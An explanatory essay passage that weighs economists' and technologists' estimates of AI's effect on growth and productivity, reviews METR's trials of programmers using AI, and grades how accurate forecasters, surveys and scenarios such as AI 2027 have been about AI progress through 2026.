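The fraction of tasks worth automating is probably the most outdated of these numbers. It came from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for their own systems, whereas language models come ready-made and get cheaper every year. The 20% figure is probably too low as well, because it describes the tools of 2023, which could not work alone for hours.

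Acemoglu's reasons for leaving out many jobs have held up better. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he excludes work that involves much contact with the physical world, such as construction, and work that depends heavily on social interaction, such as psychiatry. Robots are still unreliable at household tasks, and people may want a human psychiatrist even if a machine gives equally good advice.

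The cost saving could have risen or fallen. When AI does a whole task alone, it can save nearly 100% of the labour cost, but when someone has to check every line, it may save nothing. The table shows how much the answer depends on these inputs, and only the first row is Acemoglu's.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
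| Every exposed task is worth automating | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| The saving also doubles | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| The share of exposed tasks also doubles | 40% | 28.8% | 11.5% | 1.1% |

Other economists have reached higher figures with the same method. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used their own reading of the research and got about 0.7 points a year (cited in Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026). They got 0.8 to 1.3 points when they instead compared AI with past technological revolutions. *AI Economics* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points that Anthropic based on how people use Claude. These estimates are at least ten times Acemoglu's. An extra point a year would be a great success by historical standards, but all of these estimates are still far below the growth of 10% or more that many promoters expect.

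Promoters can predict growth of that kind only by rejecting the formula itself, and they have some reason to. The multiplication is a good approximation only for small changes, and it omits new discoveries. Acemoglu acknowledges in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* that he did not count the use of AI to predict the shapes of proteins, which won scientists a Nobel prize.

### Weak links

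Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, allows for much larger changes in AI but still expects growth to accelerate slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his favourite example. A person at an ordinary desk today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. The computer does its part of the job almost instantly, but it doesn't speed up the rest.

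Jones calls the slow parts weak links. In the strictest case, every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If a share *s* of all work becomes instantaneous and the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *s*)

If half of all work became instantaneous and the other half stayed slow, output could at most double. The same arithmetic limits an AI company whose researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

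Real companies have some ability to substitute one task for another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, companies use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. With that elasticity, the multiplier in a simple model with workers and unlimited machines is 1 / (1 − *s*)².

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Output with fixed proportions | Output with an elasticity of 0.5 |
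|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The right-hand column assumes that displaced workers can move freely to the slow tasks. If none of them could, its figures would fall to those in the middle column. The true elasticity is uncertain, with estimates both below and above one. If it is above one, the slow tasks are not weak links in this sense, because companies could use more of whatever had become cheap instead.

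The table also shows that most of the gain comes late. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output at least as much as everything before it. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect small effects while many tasks still need people, but they give little reason to think the effects will stay small.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a fuller model to American data going back to 1950. When a company replaces a worker with a machine, it usually does so when both cost the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. After 24 years, a task automated at break-even is about twice as productive as it would have been with people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if companies had automated no more tasks after 1950, total factor productivity would have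 grown 87% less by 2023.

Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with automation producing new ideas and the ideas producing more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. They call the numbers preliminary. They got one of the model's main inputs, the list of tasks companies automated each year, by asking ChatGPT, a step they describe as heroic.

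Jones is sceptical only about the speed of AI's economic effects. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he writes that faster growth is distinctly possible, although the American economy has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

### Four per cent or thirty

Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how fast the economy will grow. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) collects forecasts ranging from an extra 0.1 percentage points a year to an extra 18. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI abilities is already happening. But they think growth of 4 to 5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely. Moll has bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

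They advise people to ask how rich the country will be in 15 years, and only then to work out the growth rate. Growth of 2% a year would make it 1.35 times as rich, 4.7% twice as rich, 16.6% ten times, and 30% about fifty times. Their own baseline would be a huge change by ordinary standards, and anyone who forecasts 30% should be prepared to defend a fifty-fold increase.

Moll and Imas grant that a textbook model can easily produce explosive growth. Suppose machines worth $100 can run without workers and produce $60 of goods a year. If their owners reinvest half of this and $10 of machinery wears out each year, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, and so does output. Growth like this is impossible today because machines need workers. Robin Hanson expects human-level AI to remove that limit.

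Moll and Imas argue that such models depend on five assumptions, which are unlikely all to hold:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- Cyber attacks using AI do not destroy much of the value.
- AI takes over research and makes technology improve explosively.

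If software and food became almost free, a family would spend more of its income on things that are hard to automate, such as a nanny or a house near a good school. Sectors where productivity grows slowly would then make up a larger share of GDP as prices fell in sectors where it grows quickly.

Demand could also limit growth. The paper in Cunningham's collection that forecasts the extra 18 points also has wages falling by about 85% in its main scenario, and people who earn less buy less. In the Bank for International Settlements paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment. AI companies would then earn less from a shrinking consumer market and might have less reason to keep innovating.

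The five assumptions are probably stricter than necessary. In the example of the $100 machines, output grows by 20% a year without any improvement in technology, so explosive growth could occur even if the fifth assumption failed. The first assumption matters most, because if each machine still needs a worker, the number of machines cannot grow faster than the number of workers.

People who expect explosive growth disagree with sceptics mainly about how long the last bottlenecks, or "weak links", will limit it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones underestimates how general AI will be. Earlier machines, such as the combine harvester, did narrow jobs, so inventors had to address weak links separately. A single AI system that could learn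 almost any job might remove the remaining ones within a few years of each other. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

Past inventions can't settle this, because none could learn almost any job. Present AI systems can't yet do so either, because they don't learn lastingly on the job. Korinek, Jones and colleagues found a related limit when they modelled the years up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). Even in their most extreme scenario, AI's contribution to new ideas raised labour productivity by well under 1%, because research still depended on physical tasks. They say this is probably an underestimate, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

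Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagreed widely even when they had an incentive to agree, and suggests that their starting beliefs may differ more than their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs far more evidence to be convinced than someone who starts from the last five years of AI.

### Programmers who felt faster

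Programming should show economic effects first, because AI is especially good at it and programmers adopted it early. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers. They had worked for an average of five years on open-source projects that averaged over a million lines of code.

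Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 jobs, the researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI. They paid the programmers $150 an hour, supplied a popular AI code editor, and had them record their screens. Because the programmers defined the jobs before the random choice, writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not inflate AI's measured benefit.

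The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Specialists in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and specialists in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, but afterwards they believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown was an unusual result, and METR (2025) warned against generalising from it. These programmers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, so AI helped them less than it would help a beginner. Only 44% had used that code editor before. The study had only 16 participants, so the measurement was also imprecise, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR was particularly worried that people would conclude that AI was useless, since its own tests showed abilities improving fast.

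The gap between the programmers' impressions and their measured times matters more than the 19% figure. If experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, surveys in which employees report how much time it saves them are weak evidence, including AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Across more than 800 tasks, the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

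These figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30 to 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One compared working that way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. If she keeps those two out of the trial, it will show a saving of 10%, but the true average is 24%. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much. The trial no longer supports the claim that AI slows experienced programmers down.

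Even when programmers work faster, their company may not produce more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data that the software company Faros collected from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual programmers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs and the number of incidents had all grown several times faster than their output. Within a company, AI has sped up the writing of code, and the people who check it have become the weak link. The data don't come from an experiment, so other changes at these companies may have contributed.

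### What the American figures could show by now

The three scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues give some idea of what to look for. The table combines their figures with those in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI in 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Almost unchanged |
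| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030. But almost all of the difference between the three scenarios comes after 2027, so ordinary figures at the end of 2026 cannot show which path the economy is on. Korinek and colleagues make this point about jobs, saying that the muted effects so far are consistent with either a modest future or the very beginning of an extreme one.

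US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, partly because of business investment in AI. In *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026), the economist Larry Kotlikoff calls AI essentially the only thing driving American growth in recent years, through investment and rising share prices. This growth reflects spending on AI, but it is weak evidence of how much AI produces. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if it is never used. One quarter of 4.3% growth therefore doesn't confirm Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5%, which covers more than a decade.

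Productivity is a better test because it measures output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that productivity in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. This rules out explosive growth having already begun. It can't be used to test Acemoglu's estimate, because an effect of 0.07 points a year would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Even the top of Narayanan's range, 0.875 points, would add only about 0.3 points a year if it built up over three years. An extra 1.5 points a year should show up in the data if it lasts several years, and its absence so far is mild evidence against the more optimistic forecasts for this decade.

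GDP and productivity statistics can also leave out real benefits. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a lease instead of paying a lawyer $300 is better off, but GDP no longer includes the lawyer's fee.

AI has had little visible effect on employment so far. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May that the journalist Derek Thompson had found unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. These findings count against claims that AI has already replaced office workers on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the decade. Even in the substantial scenario, employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs would fall by only 4% by 2030, mostly after 2027.

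Hiring can also change without much effect on total employment. If companies stopped hiring beginners but kept their experienced staff, the total would hardly move at first. Comparing occupations whose work AI can do with similar occupations whose work it can't would be more informative, but Korinek and colleagues call the evidence on starting wages in AI-exposed occupations mixed.

Workers' share of income has fallen. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share, which they define more broadly, falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. One would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but high profits in a few industries can also lower it, and it had been falling for decades before language models existed.

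Figures on AI use at work should change before other measures of AI's economic effects. Narayanan's range of 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours comes from a 2024 survey, and use has certainly grown since, but from a low starting point. According to McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold*, nearly 90% of companies regularly use AI in at least one part of their business, yet only 37% of those surveyed attribute any effect on profits to it. A company counts as a user if its marketing staff draft advertisements with a chatbot, so the share of companies using AI could reach 100% without much effect on the economy. The share of working hours is more useful because it limits the possible gain. If people use AI for 3% of their hours and it makes them twice as productive in those hours, total output rises by only about 3%.

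## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been accurate?

The modest economic figures for 2026 surprised few forecasters. In October, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with the predictions of various groups and noted that most had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They were much less accurate about AI's capabilities and how much customers would pay for it, and mostly underestimated both. The forecasts that proved too high came mainly from technology executives and a few famous researchers.

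### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. They forecast the answers to 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, including four about AI benchmarks and contests. The table gives the probabilities from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

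| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad medal, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. The experts did better, but both groups scored far worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

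Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. This may be because the superforecasters tended to expect slow change, which made their forecasts worse on AI but better on climate technology. Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, but the experts overestimated its progress by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity still cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

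Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. This is a problem for sceptics who use the outside view to argue that little will change, because extending a trend is also an outside view, and the trend in AI was steep.

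### Researchers and the Millennium problems

Surveys reach many more researchers than a tournament can, but most of their answers are about dates too distant to check. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace led larger surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It is too early to score the forecasts of human-level AI from any of these surveys.

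One forecast from the December 2024 survey can already be checked. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part, and their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their own field, and Hanson also expects direct questions to produce dates that are too early. On this question, however, the researchers' date was too late. One large miss doesn't show that their other dates are also too late, but it makes it hard to assume that they are all too early.

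The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The event happened about a year after the panel answered. The median forecast was reasonable about whether it would happen but not about when, since 60% spread evenly over 15 years is only 4% a year.

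Panellists disagreed partly because some trusted Google DeepMind more than others did. In January 2025 its head had said that his staff and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company produced a solution first, but taking the statement seriously would have improved the forecast.

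Someone who posts online as Aidan McLau was bolder, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this false, though the forecast was early by only a little over eight months. Marking forecasts only as right or wrong puts optimists at a disadvantage, because a forecast that is too early fails as soon as its date passes, whereas a forecast of 2054 can't be marked wrong until the event happens or 2054 arrives. Optimistic failures are therefore overrepresented among settled forecasts at any given time.

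### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, most of whom it had reached through social media and its newsletter. They were not typical of the public, as half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

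| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
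| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

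On Cybench, some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that can break into computers attracts scrutiny. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Epoch AI thinks this was mainly because forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge create such threats, especially biological ones. But forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting companies to train hard for the test and scores to approach the maximum quickly.

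About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue, where people were both wrong and too sure of themselves.

### The revenue surprise

Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it is well above what customers paid over the past year. Some participants may have confused the two, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error, because the survey gave an annualised figure as the starting point. That figure was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and the three companies' combined total was closer to $6.4 billion by December. Many participants expected revenue to double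 or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion, which was a 4.8-fold increase.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third of the 421, made the same mistake. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her 2025 forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, whereas people usually accuse AI forecasters of the opposite.

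*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described year by year how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Even this notoriously aggressive forecast underestimated the leading AI company's revenue.

| Forecast | Companies and date | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
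| Cotra | The same | $17 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | Not yet known |
| Todd | Leading developers, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known |

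Todd thinks that his own figure may turn out too high. If so, it will be the only one in the table that did.

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results mostly support this, except for revenue. That exception is important because customers rarely pay year after year for something that doesn't benefit them. But revenue of $100 billion would be only about 0.1% of world output, so a sceptic could have underestimated revenue tenfold and still been right that AI would have little effect on national statistics by 2026.

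### Todd's scoring of 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low on ability as well. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score had passed 32% by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was close to the 97% he had predicted for 2030.

Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also faster than forecast. Todd predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast for every group, but the best model reached 53% a year before then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, three quarters of the superforecasters had expected less than 60% on the test's hard problems even by 2030.

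The forecasts of time horizons were more accurate. In a later round, when the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, all three groups expected a horizon of between three and four hours by the end of 2026. Models passed three hours in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looks about right if METR's latest measurements imply roughly five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows that superforecasters had changed their outlook. Four years earlier they had been the more pessimistic group on AI, but their median date for eight-hour tasks at 80% success was now 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

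The panel also underestimated AI's spread at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. This error was much smaller than the errors on mathematics and programming.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says he underestimated it too, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-class problem by December 2027. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated small percentage gains on very hard tests as small improvements, which he could have avoided by comparing odds.

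His ranking covers only 18 months, during which progress sped up. Anyone who tends to predict fast progress will look good over such a period, whether or not they have any skill. Over a different period, or for a different technology, the optimists look much worse.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. Hinton based this forecast on progress in one part of the job. Software has become good at finding abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

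Self-driving cars are the longest-running example of overoptimistic forecasts. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said fully self-driving Teslas would arrive within about a year. Driverless taxis from other companies now carry passengers in several cities, so the technology was possible, but Musk's dates for Tesla were repeatedly too early.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim seven months later and concluded that it had not come true, even on the generous reading that it applied only to Amodei's own company. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers, so the change Amodei predicted was happening, but more slowly than he had expected.

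AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled forecasts as missed: Hinton's, Amodei's, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, so its 20% success rate can't be generalised to all optimists. Six more forecasts were still open in September, three of them on track.

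The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That's a 48% success rate, or 57% with half marks for the partly correct ones. Nobody can tell whether this is good without a probability for each forecast, because getting half right would be impressive if the forecasts were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties.

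Sceptics have made accurate short-term forecasts too. During 2025 Gary Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of the year no single system would manage more than four of the tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet.

Todd suggests treating what company leaders say will happen in six months as likely to happen in six to 18. This would have worked for Amodei's forecast about code but not for Musk's about cars. A company can hand coding to a model as soon as the model is good enough, whereas a self-driving car has to cope with snow, roadworks and regulators. Fortune (2025) reports that many researchers see executives' forecasts of human-level AI as marketing, and such forecasts help to justify enormous investments, which is a good reason to add some months to an executive's date. But forecasters who ignored the executives in 2025 mostly did worse than those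 who took their forecasts and pushed the dates back.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled *AI 2027* with numbers and dates, which makes it unusually easy to score. They called 2027 the most likely year for its main events, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought long delays were more likely than an early arrival.

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, grades the scenario by its pace. If AI takes 16 months to make the progress that the scenario allotted to 12, progress is running at 75% of the predicted speed. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, but its market value was well behind. Counting each prediction separately,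 instead of averaging within categories first, gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at roughly 70 to 90% of what its scenario had predicted. Its biggest error was about public attention, which had not grown as predicted, at least in the survey the group used. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, which had not happened.

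The forecasters graded their own work, although they publish the calculations. Even at the lower figure, the scenario did better than most expert forecasts of the same period. Many readers had dismissed it as science fiction, but its error was a few months for each year, while the typical researcher was wrong by decades about mathematics.

The comparison shifted again in November, when Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. That would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimate is subject to the uncertainty in METR's figures, but it means that some of the most optimistic forecasters had been too cautious about the development they consider most important.

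Their longer-range dates have been much less stable than their short-range predictions. Over 2025 the team moved its dates later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming back to an earlier one, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the whole team said that AI researchers better than the best human ones would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had recently given even odds that this would happen after 2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but swings of this size show that two years of unusually detailed tracking had not fixed the date to within a year or two.

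The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's main claims in mid-2026 and found three on track, two undecided and two too early to judge. The one clear failure was a prediction about the industry, that freely downloadable models would fade.

### From next year's scores to the next decade

Forecasters have done best on questions with a recent trend to extend. FrontierMath scores are public, while public concern about AI and its use in hospitals depend on what many people decide to do. Organisers also prefer questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, which favours measurable skills. The record therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can run a business or exercise good judgement, the abilities sceptics doubt most.

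There are also fewer independent successes and failures than there seem to be, because many of them result from the same few developments. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and programming within the same few months, so a single guess about these models would have made a forecaster right or wrong about all three subjects.

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' lead over the superforecasters depends heavily on how closely the four AI results were linked. If each group's probabilities are treated as one person's and the results were independent, the superforecasters gave all four together a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' figures multiply to about 1 in 500, which makes their forecasts look 65 times better. If instead a single cause drove all four results, so that an Olympiad medal guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four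 is the chance of the medal. That was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, a less than fourfold difference. The true ratio is somewhere between these two, but nobody knows where.

Accuracy over one or two years has also not been shown to carry over to longer forecasts. In the tournament, the correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100 was close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI. Ege Erdil, for example, expects human-level AI much later than Eli Lifland does, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is, so next year's scores can't settle their disagreement.

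More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

By then the most accurate forecasters may be AI systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) admits that a year earlier he had doubted whether language models were the right tool for forecasting. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and in August AI agents held half of the top ten places in a public tournament. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how quickly that accuracy falls on other kinds of question.

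## Which predictions about AI progress are hard to falsify?

Nobody can grade a forecast that has no date or gives nothing to measure. Many of the best-known claims about AI lack a date or a measurable outcome, so people can keep making them for years, whatever happens.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he reached this view by comparing Einstein with Freud. Einstein's theory implied that heavy bodies bend light, which seemed very unlikely under the physics of the time. If astronomers had found otherwise in 1919, the theory would have failed. But Popper thought Freud's followers could explain any human behaviour he could imagine. He concluded that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

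Predictions about AI progress are hard to falsify because they always depend on side assumptions as well as on a theory. If a sceptic predicts that a model will fail an exam because it only memorises, and it passes, she can say that the questions had leaked. If a promoter predicts a jump in productivity and none comes, he can blame slow managers or poor statistics. Any of these excuses may be true. Popper accepted that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, since the observation itself may be mistaken. But he objected to Marxists who, as he saw it, kept adding assumptions to explain away failed predictions.

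Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good repairs to a theory from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls his approach a radical revision of Popper's. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos accepts a revised theory only if it leads to the discovery of new facts. The excuse about leaked questions passes this test because it implies that scores will fall on fresh questions. They did fall somewhat on the MMLU exam. The excuse also implies that models will fail on problems nobody has solved, but that prediction was wrong.

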